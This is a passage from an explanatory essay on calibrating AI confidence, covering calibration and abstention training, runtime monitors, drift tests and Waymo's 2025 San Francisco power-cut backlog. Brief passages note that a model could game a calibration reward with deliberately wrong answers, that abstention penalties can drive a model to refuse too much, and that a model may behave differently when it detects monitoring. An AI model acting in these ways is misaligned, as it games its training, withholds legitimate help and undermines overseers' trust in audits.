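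The direct forecasts from GPT-5.6 Sol, a July 2026 model, are also the closest thing here to a repeat of Kaddour's experiment on a newer model. GPT-5.6 Sol was judging other models' work rather than its own, but it was just as overconfident. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, an ECE of 0.58 with a success rate of 39% implies an average forecast of about 97%, and an AUROC of 0.50 means the forecasts were no better than chance at picking which attempts to check. A stronger version of the same model did better on the geometry conjectures described earlier. For office workflows, a firm using GPT-5.6 Sol as a reviewer would do better to ask about each requirement separately than to ask whether the job is done.

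## Training experiments: can calibration be taught?

Training causes some of the overconfidence that the earlier experiments measured. Charts reproduced by Kalai and colleagues show that GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice options were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns to favour those that score well.

### How ordinary training affects confidence

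Suppose the text a model learned from supports a limit of ten days with 60% probability and thirty days with 40%. Pretraining scores the model on the probability it gave to the word that came next, so it does best by giving "ten" 60% and "thirty" 40%. Reinforcement learning scores whole answers. The score may come from a program that checks the answer or, in preference training, from a model of what human raters like. If a right answer earns 1 point and the model says "ten" with probability *x*, its average score is

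$$0.6x + 0.4(1-x) = 0.4 + 0.2x$$

which is highest when *x* is 1. The probability of "ten" therefore moves towards 100%, although the evidence for it is no stronger than before. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model, which limits this drift.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites studies going back to 2019 in which models became overconfident after reinforcement learning. It also cites Tian and others (2023), who found that after preference training a model's stated confidence was better calibrated than its token probabilities. The GPT-4 charts show worse calibration in token probabilities, so other confidence signals don't necessarily get worse.

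A model's stated confidence may be poorly calibrated even before reinforcement learning. Damani and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small pretrained model, for answers and confidence on six sets of questions. It was right 53.3% of the time, and its ECE of 0.40 implies an average confidence of about 93%. After ordinary reinforcement learning on a different set, HotpotQA, it was right 53.9% of the time on the same six sets, with an ECE of 0.46 and an AUROC of 0.50. These figures are consistent with the model saying "100%" after practically every answer. On HotpotQA itself, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%.

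Overconfidence also has causes other than rewards. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that image classifiers and language models were better calibrated early in training or fine-tuning and became overconfident as training continued. Its remedy is to penalise a model for departing from its own early predictions.

### Rescaling confidence afterwards

The cheapest repair leaves the model alone and corrects its numbers. Platt scaling takes a confidence *q* and computes

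$$q' = \sigma\!\left(a\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q} + b\right)$$

where σ is the same function as in the probe formula, and an engineer fits *a* and *b* to graded past answers. Temperature scaling has only one setting, the temperature *T*. For a single confidence number, it is the same formula with *a* = 1/*T* and *b* = 0.

System B from the first section was right 90% of the time when it reported 95% confidence and 40% of the time when it reported 60%. Platt scaling with *a* = 1.02 and *b* = −0.82 corrects both confidence levels. Temperature scaling can't do this, because it only moves confidence towards or away from 50%. A temperature of 2 turns 95% into 81% and 60% into 55%, and no temperature can turn 60% into 40%.

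As long as *a* is positive, the formula keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so the AUROC stays at 0.79. For the Qwen model that always says "100%", the best possible correction on HotpotQA is to say "63%" every time. That would bring its ECE to about 0 but turn it into another System A.

There are two exceptions. Fitting separate curves for legal and medical questions can change the order between a legal answer and a medical one, though not among the legal answers. Temperature scaling can also reorder questions when it is applied to a whole list of options. Suppose a model gives three options 72%, 14% and 14% on one question, and 70%, 29% and 1% on another. A temperature of 2 lowers the top options to 53% and 57%, so the second question now has the higher confidence. Such changes depend on how the remaining probability is spread and add no new information about which answer is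 right.

The correction also depends on the cases used to fit it. *On Mixup Training* (2019) compared temperature scaling with mixup, which trains an image classifier on blends of two pictures, with their labels blended too. The temperature-scaled network was noticeably more confident than the mixup network on images of pure random noise but more cautious on real pictures of unfamiliar kinds, so good behaviour on one sort of unfamiliar input didn't guarantee it on another.

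### A warm-up on random noise

*Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (Cheon and Paik, 2024) describes a method that uses random noise to prevent overconfidence before training begins. A version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026, according to *AI Learns to Say "I'm Not Sure"*, an announcement by KAIST, the South Korean university where both researchers work. They trace part of the problem to the random weights that networks usually start with. An untrained network with ten categories should give each a probability of about 10%, but theirs often strongly favoured one.

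The warm-up trains the network on random noise paired with random labels. The labels are unrelated to the noise, so the network can only reduce its errors by giving each category a probability of about 10%. Training on real pictures then starts from that state. The idea comes from the brain's spontaneous activity before birth.

The main tests trained small networks, in one case with six layers and 4,000 images, to sort pictures into ten categories. Average confidence was well above accuracy without the warm-up. With it, the remaining gap between confidence and accuracy across ten networks was small enough to be chance, and accuracy was slightly higher. The warm-up improved calibration at every network depth and amount of data tried, most in deep networks with little data. After the warm-up alone, confidence was also near 10% on real pictures the network had never seen.

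Cheon and Paik present hallucination in language models as an example of the same problem, and KAIST expects the method to help generative AI. But generative models are very different from small image classifiers. GPT-4's token probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining but became less so by the end of training, and it isn't clear that a warm-up at the very start would prevent this.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

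Damani and colleagues changed the reward instead. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, the model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence *q*. Its reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the squared error behind the Brier score. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward works out as

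$$p^2 - (p-q)^2$$

The last term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true probability, and any other number costs points. What remains, *p*², is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The tenant's question, with a 60% chance that the limit is ten days, gives:

| Answer and stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days, 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
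| Ten days, 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| Ten days, 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| Thirty days, 40% | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| An absurd answer, 0% | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last row shows a flaw in some earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone. A model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Adding the point for correctness removes this incentive only if the penalty has a limit, as the squared error does. With the logarithmic penalty, which has no limit, "ten days, 60%" would average −0.07, less than the 0 that the absurd answer would still get.

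Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from some questions so that the answer would often be uncertain. They tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
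|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a second model trained to judge its answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration rewards | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Calibration rewards barely reduced accuracy on HotpotQA and improved both calibration and discrimination. Rescaling could not have improved both for a model that always reports "100%" confidence. The advantage over ordinary training held on the other datasets, but the ECE there was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers across attempts. On HotpotQA, a simpler signal, the average token probability of the ordinary model's answers, ranked answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.72, but its AUROC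 on the other datasets was only 0.60. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.36, though rescaling could probably have fixed much of that.

The results were less impressive after training on mathematics. On mathematics, the separate judge had an AUROC of 0.78 and the calibration-trained model 0.67, and both had an ECE of 0.10. Fine-tuning the model on 500 written analyses of uncertainty before calibration training raised its AUROC to 0.78 but lowered its accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

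Rewarding calibration improves it more than telling a model to think about its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues told the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The calibration-trained model still had an ECE of just 0.09 when told to skip the analysis, and it wrote less than half as much.

The formula is the same as in the earlier reward that Xuan and colleagues tested, when their 3-billion-parameter model lost about half its accuracy on Natural Questions. The proof identifies the best possible behaviour but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 15% adds 0.10 to an ordinary reward, but only 0.02 to *p*². A model that gets most questions wrong therefore gains little by improving its answers and can do nearly as well by reporting low confidence. This may explain why the larger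 Qwen model kept its accuracy and the smaller one didn't. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward by also using confidence stated during the reasoning, aiming to improve calibration without losing much accuracy.

### Feedback on self-assessment

A model can also learn from how well it judges itself. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, aimed for the faithful uncertainty that Yona and colleagues propose, in which stated confidence matches how consistently the model gives the same answer. (Yona is also one of the authors here.) Training works as follows:

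1. The model writes several replies to a question and attaches a confidence to each sentence.
2. The trainer estimates the model's consistency on each sentence from repeated samples, and counts the sentence as faithful if the two numbers are close.
3. The model predicts what share of its sentences are faithful. The trainer computes *Z*, which is 1 minus the squared error of that prediction.
4. Replies that score above the group's average become more likely, and those below it less likely. If a reply has above-average faithfulness, the trainer multiplies that part of its advantage by 1 + *Z*.

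Suppose 80% of a reply's sentences are faithful, which puts its faithfulness reward 0.3 above average. If the model predicted 80%, *Z* is 1 and the advantage doubles to 0.6. If it predicted 20%, *Z* is 0.64 and the advantage is 0.49. A reply with a bad self-assessment still gets most of the increase, so part of the benefit may come from giving good replies more weight.

The models trained on 2,000 trivia questions. The table gives averages over ten sets of questions. A faithfulness of 1 is perfect. The Brier score, unlike faithfulness, depends on whether the answers are right.

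| | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Trained without the feedback | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Trained with the feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Trained without the feedback | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Trained with the feedback | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

Liu and colleagues report gains of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning. The 63% gain was for Qwen, which did not become more faithful when trained without the feedback. Llama gained 9%, and its Brier score was better without the feedback. Both trained models were more faithful than Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70) and GPT-5 (0.61), even when the larger models were given prompts designed to help them. Faithfulness doesn't cover errors that a model makes consistently.

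### Rewards for abstaining

Other methods train the model to withhold doubtful answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks as a training reward, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. A λ of 1 corresponds to a confidence target of 50%, and a λ of 100 to 99%. *TruthRL* (2025) uses λ = 1 and found that this three-way reward preserved abstention, while an ordinary two-way reward, which scores abstaining the same as an error, soon drove it almost to zero.

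The penalty can also make a model refuse too much. Suppose a model writes eight replies to a question, six wrong and two that abstain. With λ = 1 the average score is −0.75, so abstaining, which scores 0, is above average and becomes more likely. This happens whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, which may be true of most questions early in training. If all eight replies eventually abstain, they all score the same, and the model learns nothing more from that question. *KARL* (2026) describes this as an irreversible collapse.

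One response is to vary the reward for abstaining by question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains agents that search the web, first estimates the model's chance of answering each training question correctly and gives a larger reward for abstaining when that chance is low. During training, it lowers this reward if the model abstains too often and raises it if the model abstains too rarely.

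*Abstain-R1* (2026) instead deducts a point for saying "I don't know" to a question that has an answer, but deducts nothing for a wrong answer. On unanswerable questions, abstaining earns 0.3 points, or a full point if the model also correctly explains what is missing. This teaches a model to notice a missing detail, such as the county. But once the tenant names her county, her question has an answer, and the model scores higher for giving a wrong deadline than for admitting it doesn't know.

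Abstention training also builds a threshold into the model. A homework helper and a medical assistant need different values of λ, so each might need its own training. If a model's stated confidence is accurate, each user can set the threshold, as Chow's rule requires.

### What the models learn

An improved score on unfamiliar questions doesn't show what the model has learned to detect. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, using ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic without reasoning first. The researchers then trained each model, with adapters and a probe, to predict before answering how much probability it would give to the right option. They held out whole topics, such as philosophy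 and ophthalmology, for testing.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no relation to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. The trained probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 on the held-out topics. (The comparison is slightly unfair because the first figure comes from written numbers and the second from a probe.)

The researchers also measured output consistency, which is high when a model puts nearly all its probability on one option, right or wrong. If a model puts 97% on a wrong option and 1% on each of the other three, its accuracy on that question is 1%, but its consistency is 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that had learned to predict its accuracy would report low confidence on this question, while one that had learned to predict its consistency would report high confidence.

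On held-out medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was far too high on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option, and never fell below 25%, the level of a random guess. In arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). However, the arithmetic topics were very similar to one another, and the held-out topic lay between topics the model had trained on.

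To test whether similarity was the reason, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on every set of questions. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on medical and academic ones. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training data. The trend was clear on average, but individual questions varied a lot, with a correlation of 0.49. Confidence came to track consistency early in training and accuracy only later.

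Yax and colleagues interpret consistency as first-person knowledge, because the model can read it from its own internal state on any question. Confidence that follows accuracy is more like the knowledge of an outside observer who has learned from the model's results which topics it does badly on. That knowledge doesn't extend to topics where nobody has graded the model.

Consistency is still useful because consistent answers are more often right. It may also explain some of the improvement that Damani and colleagues found on unfamiliar question sets, though their experiments don't test this. Suppose a firm trains its assistant's confidence on medical and scientific questions and then offers it to tenants. The assistant is consistent on 800 of 1,000 eviction questions and right on 720 of those. If its confidence follows consistency, the 80 wrong answers get the same high confidence as the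 720 right ones. Platt scaling on a graded sample could lower the stated confidence to 90%, which is accurate on average across the 800, but a tenant given a wrong deadline would see the same 90% as tenants given one of the 720 right answers.

The experiment doesn't show whether larger models, or models that reason before answering, do better. If they don't, a firm that wants to use a model's confidence to detect this kind of error needs to train the model on graded eviction questions, including some from counties with unusual deadlines.

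## Runtime monitors: unfamiliar inputs, drift and falling accuracy

Suppose the firm does that training, and its assistant's confidence on eviction questions is accurate when the service opens. Six months later, the legislature cuts the time limit for appeals from ten days to five. The assistant still answers "ten days" with 97% confidence, because neither the model nor the questions have changed. The firm needs a runtime monitor to detect such a failure.

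### What a monitor can watch

A monitor can watch inputs, outputs, internal signals or results. For the tenant's assistant, an input signal might be a sudden rise in questions from a county it has rarely dealt with. Outputs include the answers, the stated confidence and the rate of refusals. Internal signals include token probabilities and activations. A result might be a court's rejection of a late appeal. The first three are available immediately but are only indirect evidence of an error. A result is direct evidence, but it may take weeks to arrive. After the change in the law, the inputs, outputs and internal signals all look normal, and only the results get worse.

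Shakarian groups detectors of single errors by how they work. Some are separate models that learn to predict mistakes. In one system for solving Sudoku, a neural network fills in the grid, a second network marks the cells that look wrong, and a conventional solver corrects them. Others compare the main model with alternative models for the same task and learn which disagreements indicate an error. A critique model also explains what is wrong, so that the main model can revise its answer. Consistency checks apply rules to the output. For example, a program could reject any filing date that falls after the deadline the assistant gave. That rule would not help after the change in the law, because the wrong date would still be consistent with the wrong deadline.

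### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The simplest detector of unfamiliar inputs uses a classifier's own confidence. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, cite a 2016 paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel for this approach. Suppose a legal-aid office has a classifier that sorts letters into ten kinds of housing case. The detector works as follows:

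1. Run the classifier on 1,000 housing letters that played no part in its training, and record the highest of the ten probabilities for each letter.
2. Choose a tolerated rate of false alarms, such as 5%, and take the 50th lowest of the 1,000 scores as the threshold. Suppose this is 58%.
3. Flag any new letter whose highest probability is 58% or less.
4. Run the detector on letters about other subjects, such as divorce, and count how many it flags.

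This method can fail because the ten probabilities must add up to 100% even when no category fits. A letter about a boundary dispute might get about 10% for each category, and the detector would flag it. But if the letter contains the words "notice" and "property", the classifier might give "eviction" 96%, and the letter would pass. The score measures only doubt about which category fits best, so a letter that fits none can go undetected. Later versions rescale the probabilities, compare the top two categories or combine several networks, but they still depend on the classifier's outputs for inputs it wasn't trained on.

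Garg and colleagues' results suggest that this reaction is often too weak. They tested image classifiers on new subgroups of familiar categories, as if a network trained on some breeds of dog had to recognise others. On a dataset with 17 categories of living things, average confidence differed from accuracy by 26 percentage points, even after temperature scaling. The gap was 10 points when the subgroups were familiar but the pictures had changed in other ways. Confidence probably fell much less than accuracy on the new subgroups, which would make the drop in accuracy hard to detect from confidence alone.

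In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) also prove that detection is not learnable in general, meaning that no algorithm can be guaranteed to get arbitrarily close to the best possible detector for every kind of unfamiliar input, however much training data it has. This is because the training data contains only familiar inputs. Suppose two offices have identical housing letters for training, but one later receives stray letters about divorce and the other receives stray letters about mortgages. Any algorithm will produce the same detector for both offices, although the best detector for each may differ. The problem is worse when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. A letter about removing a former partner from a lease could be a housing case or a divorce case, and the best boundary depends on how many of each will arrive.

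Detection becomes learnable under some assumptions. Fang and colleagues show that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, ordinary fully connected networks can learn to detect the unfamiliar ones if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs and letters of limited length technically meet this condition, but so many are possible that a realistic sample covers almost none of them. A more useful result is that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones clearly differ from the familiar ones in both subject and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

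Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic. Roughly, uniform learnability requires a single sample size that is enough in every case, while non-uniform learnability lets the necessary size vary by case. They find that several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement. An office that doesn't know which case it is in still wouldn't know how many letters to collect. It can test its detector on divorce and mortgage letters, but it can't check the assumptions for kinds of letter nobody has thought of.

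### Testing for drift

Drift tests look for changes in a whole stream of cases. A common one is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two samples of a single measurement. An engineer might store the average token probability of 500 answers from the first month and compare it with that of the latest 500 answers. At every possible value, she calculates the share of each sample at or below it. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. With *n* cases in one sample and *m* in the other, she raises an alarm at the usual 5% level if

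$$D > 1.36\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

With 500 cases in each sample, the threshold is 0.086. If 20% of the old answers and 31% of the new ones score 0.70 or less, *D* is at least 0.11, so the test raises an alarm.

The alarm does not show whether accuracy has fallen. With 100,000 cases in each sample, the threshold drops to 0.006, so a harmless change in how people phrase their questions can trigger it. An engineer who tests 20 measurements every day at the 5% level will get about one false alarm a day when nothing has changed. A stricter level for each test reduces false alarms but makes real changes harder to detect.

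The test can also miss a serious change in a small group. If the tenant's county supplies 5% of the questions and only those questions change, the true difference between the two distributions can't exceed 0.05. The threshold is well above that for samples of 500 and falls to 0.05 only with about 1,500 cases in each sample. No test of this kind would detect the change in the law, however many cases it used.

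### Estimating accuracy without labels

Garg and colleagues developed a method called average thresholded confidence to estimate how many new answers are right without grading any of them. It needs a graded sample from before the shift:

1. Grade 1,000 old answers. Suppose 900 are right, for an error rate of 10%.
2. Give each answer a score that tends to be higher for right answers. This can be the highest probability or a measure of how concentrated all the probabilities are.
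3. Find the threshold below which exactly 10% of the scores fall. Suppose it is 0.62.
4. Score 1,000 new, ungraded answers and count those below 0.62. If there are 180, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

Only the totals have to match, so the 100 old answers below the threshold don't have to be the 100 wrong ones. The method estimates an error rate without identifying the errors. It also doesn't need calibrated confidence, because the threshold will be higher for a model that is generally overconfident.

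The table compares it with two alternatives. One uses the model's average confidence as the estimate of its accuracy. The other trains two copies of the network separately and uses the share of cases on which they disagree as the estimated error rate. The figures are the average differences between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| Test data | Average confidence | Disagreement of two copies | Average thresholded confidence |
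|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected ImageNet photographs | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Online comments | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| 17 kinds of living thing, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| 17 kinds of living thing, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| 26 kinds of non-living thing, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The thresholded method was the most accurate of the three in every row, but its estimates for new subgroups were typically wrong by 11 or 18 points, which is too inaccurate for an alarm meant to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%. The experiments used image classifiers and a small language model fine-tuned to classify text, so the good results may not apply to a chatbot's free-text answers.

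Garg and colleagues studied when the method works in a simple model with two clues, one that is always reliable and a shortcut that usually points to the right answer. When the shortcut becomes less reliable, the method correctly estimates the fall in accuracy. But if the reliable clue takes a narrower range of values in the new data, the method can overestimate accuracy.

No method can avoid such failures entirely. Garg and colleagues prove that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data can be worked out only if the old labelled data, the new unlabelled data and the assumptions about the shift together determine how the right answers depend on the inputs. The change in the law is the clearest example, because it changed the right answer to the same questions.

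Even a milder shift can leave the answer open. Suppose a program labels tenants' messages urgent if they mention a court date. In 1,000 old messages, 450 of the 500 urgent ones mentioned a date and so did 150 of the 500 others, so the program was right 80% of the time. This month, 780 of 1,000 messages mention a date, up from 600. Two common assumptions give different estimates of its accuracy:

- Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and right answers doesn't. A message with a date is still urgent 75% of the time, and one without a date is still not urgent 87.5% of the time. Accuracy is 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.875, or about 78%.
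- Under label shift, the mix of right answers changes but the messages within each class look the same as before. If 800 of the messages are now urgent, 720 of those and 60 of the other 200 mention a date, which gives the observed 780. Accuracy is then (720 + 140) / 1,000, or 86%.

The unlabelled messages fit both accounts equally well, so they can't reveal whether accuracy has fallen or risen.

Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an assumption. If 950 messages mentioned a date, label shift alone could not explain it, because even urgent messages mention one only 90% of the time. Covariate shift also requires that every new kind of input appeared in the old data, which an engineer can partly check. But she would need to look up some right answers to confirm that the relation between questions and right answers is unchanged. Conformal guarantees have the same problem when new cases differ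 from the calibration sample.

### Auditing a sample

The firm could have a lawyer check 200 randomly chosen answers each month. If the normal error rate is 5%, chance alone will move the monthly figure up and down, with a standard deviation (sigma) of about 1.5 percentage points. A traditional alarm threshold is three sigma above normal:

$$0.05 + 3\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times 0.95}{200}} = 0.096$$

The alarm sounds when the sample contains 20 or more errors. If the true error rate doubles to 10%, the expected number of errors is 20, so the alarm sounds in only about 53% of months. There is a 10% chance that three months pass without an alarm. If the assistant answers 5,000 questions a month, the doubling causes 250 extra errors in each of those months.

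The firm can lower the threshold or check more answers:

| Monthly audit | Errors that trigger the alarm | Chance of an alarm in a month with 10% errors | False alarms at the normal 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 answers, three sigma | 20 | 53% | One in about 31 years |
| 200 answers, two sigma | 17 | 79% | One in about 3½ years |
| 800 answers, three sigma | 59 | Over 99% | One in about 36 years |

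For a monthly audit, a two-sigma threshold is better than three sigma unless the firm can check 800 answers. Two sigma raises a false alarm every few years, which means a few days of extra checking for the lawyer, but a missed doubling harms hundreds of tenants.

### Alarms for rare failures

False alarms are a bigger problem for a monitor that checks every case. Suppose failures occur in 1% of cases, and the monitor has a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of failures) and a specificity of 90% (it passes 90% of good cases). Of 10,000 cases, 100 are failures, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 good cases. The share of alarms that are right is

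$$\frac{90}{90+990} = 8.3\%$$

For half the alarms to be right at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 99.1%.

An alarm that is right only 8% of the time may still be worth investigating. At the prices used earlier for Chow's rule, 100 for an error and 5 for an escalation, checking all 1,080 flagged cases costs 5,400 and prevents 90 errors that would have cost 9,000. If an error cost only 50, the checks would cost more than they saved. This calculation assumes that reviewers catch every failure they are sent, but they may miss some when eleven out of twelve alarms are false.

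A second, cheaper test can filter the alarms before a person looks at them. If it has the same sensitivity and specificity as the first test and its mistakes are independent, the remaining alarms include 81 failures and 99 good cases, so 45% of them are correct. Together, the two tests miss 19 failures instead of 10. The share of correct alarms rises less if both tests wrongly flag the same good cases, which may happen when both use the same model.

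### Fallback controllers

If a failure would happen too quickly for a person to intervene, an alarm needs to trigger an automatic response. In the Simplex architecture, a design from control engineering, a complex controller does the normal work and a simple, trusted one takes over when necessary. A switch continually checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe if the handover waited until the next check. If it couldn't, the switch hands over control immediately.

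Suppose a learned controller steers a delivery robot with a top speed of 2 metres per second. The trusted controller can only brake, and it can stop the robot from top speed within 1 metre. The switch checks the distance to the nearest obstacle ten times a second, so the robot can travel up to 0.2 metres between checks. The trusted controller must therefore take over whenever an obstacle is 1.2 metres away or less. If the obstacle is 1.25 metres away at one check, it is at least 1.05 metres away at the next, and the robot can still stop in time. This argument holds however badly the learned controller behaves, so nobody has to verify the neural network. It does assume that the brakes work, the obstacle is stationary, the sensor detects it and stopping is safe.

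*AI Training Manager* (Rao and Advani, 2026) uses a related design to supervise the training of other models. GPT-5.4, a language model, reads measurements from a training run and proposes changes to settings such as the learning rate. A fixed program accepts a change only if the setting is on a permitted list, the new value is within a set range and the step is small enough. If the program rejects a proposal, the model gets one retry, and if that also fails, the settings stay as they are. In the experiments with a simulated robot arm, the supervisor could also restore an earlier saved version after a sustained decline.

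The researchers deliberately chose bad settings and compared supervised runs with runs that kept those settings. The share of safe, successful reaches by the robot arm rose from 41% to 71% when the settings were too cautious, and from 12% to 76% when they were too aggressive. In a small language model trained on too few stories, supervision lowered the final validation loss (error on new stories) by 54%. Each condition had only three runs. The unsupervised language model was also easy to beat, because it did well at first and then got worse, and stopping early would have prevented much of the damage. The fixed program limits the harm a bad proposal can do, but it doesn't check whether the proposal is good.

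### Language-model applications and agents

The tenant's filing agent has nothing like a brake, but some of its steps are harder to undo than others. A simple program could let it search and fill in forms freely, but block it from paying or submitting anything unless the filing date is within the limit in an official table that a lawyer keeps up to date. This check would have caught the change in the law if the lawyer had updated the table.

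Monitoring methods for such systems are still immature. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They point out that an agent given the same task twice may do it differently, so a changed output isn't in itself evidence of drift. An agent's work may also be spread over many computers, which makes it hard to assemble a complete log. Correct answers for comparison are often late, expensive or unavailable.

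People may be unable to keep up with the volume, so some developers use a second language model as a judge. The judge makes its own errors, and Ilia and Aziz found that these can make a poor confidence signal look like a good one. Developers can also monitor the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Rao and colleagues cite work that found early promise in this but called for more research on how to build such monitors. They also warn that a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being monitored. If so, good results during an audit would not guarantee good behaviour at other times.

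### Escalation overload: Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

Escalation works only if someone is available to respond. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo's own account, explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

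SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported on a hearing about the incident in March 2026. More than 1,500 Waymo cars had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. The cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives a milder account, in which most cars pulled over and parked and 63 stopped in junctions. It also attributes the stoppages to the loss of the 5G mobile network, which Waymo's account doesn't mention. If the network did fail, extra staff alone would not have solved the problem.

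According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote staff to cars. But CBS News reports that the company said about 70 people were on duty worldwide at any time. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports a fleet of more than 2,500 cars, or about 36 per person on duty.

That ratio can be adequate on a normal day and fail quickly in an emergency. Suppose each request takes one minute, so 70 people can answer 4,200 an hour. If every car sends one request an hour, 2,500 arrive and the staff are busy 60% of the time. If every car sends two, 5,000 arrive and the backlog grows by 800 an hour. A power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once, but planners often set staffing levels on the assumption that cars run into difficulty independently.

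Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some of the waiting robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. It suggested that prioritising cars this way is difficult when the system treats each one as independent. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software.

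Chow's rule assumes a fixed penalty for escalation, but here the penalty rose with the length of the queue. A car loses little by asking for confirmation when staff answer within seconds, but if the answer takes many minutes and the car is blocking an ambulance, it may be safer for the car to proceed cautiously at a lower level of confidence. Waymo has moved in this direction by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. In its account, Waymo doesn't say how often remote staff had overruled a car, a figure needed to judge how many confirmations it can safely drop.

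A sudden rise in requests across the fleet indicates a common cause, so Waymo could have used the request rate as a signal to stop taking new passengers and park cars before the queue grew. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that Waymo was still carrying passengers at 4 p.m. and paused the service at 6 p.m. Fourteen minutes before the pause, the mayor had texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine.

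Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that the federal government should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Waymo cars were again involved in gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked California to set statewide standards for autonomous vehicles during major events and emergencies.

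### What public bodies ask for

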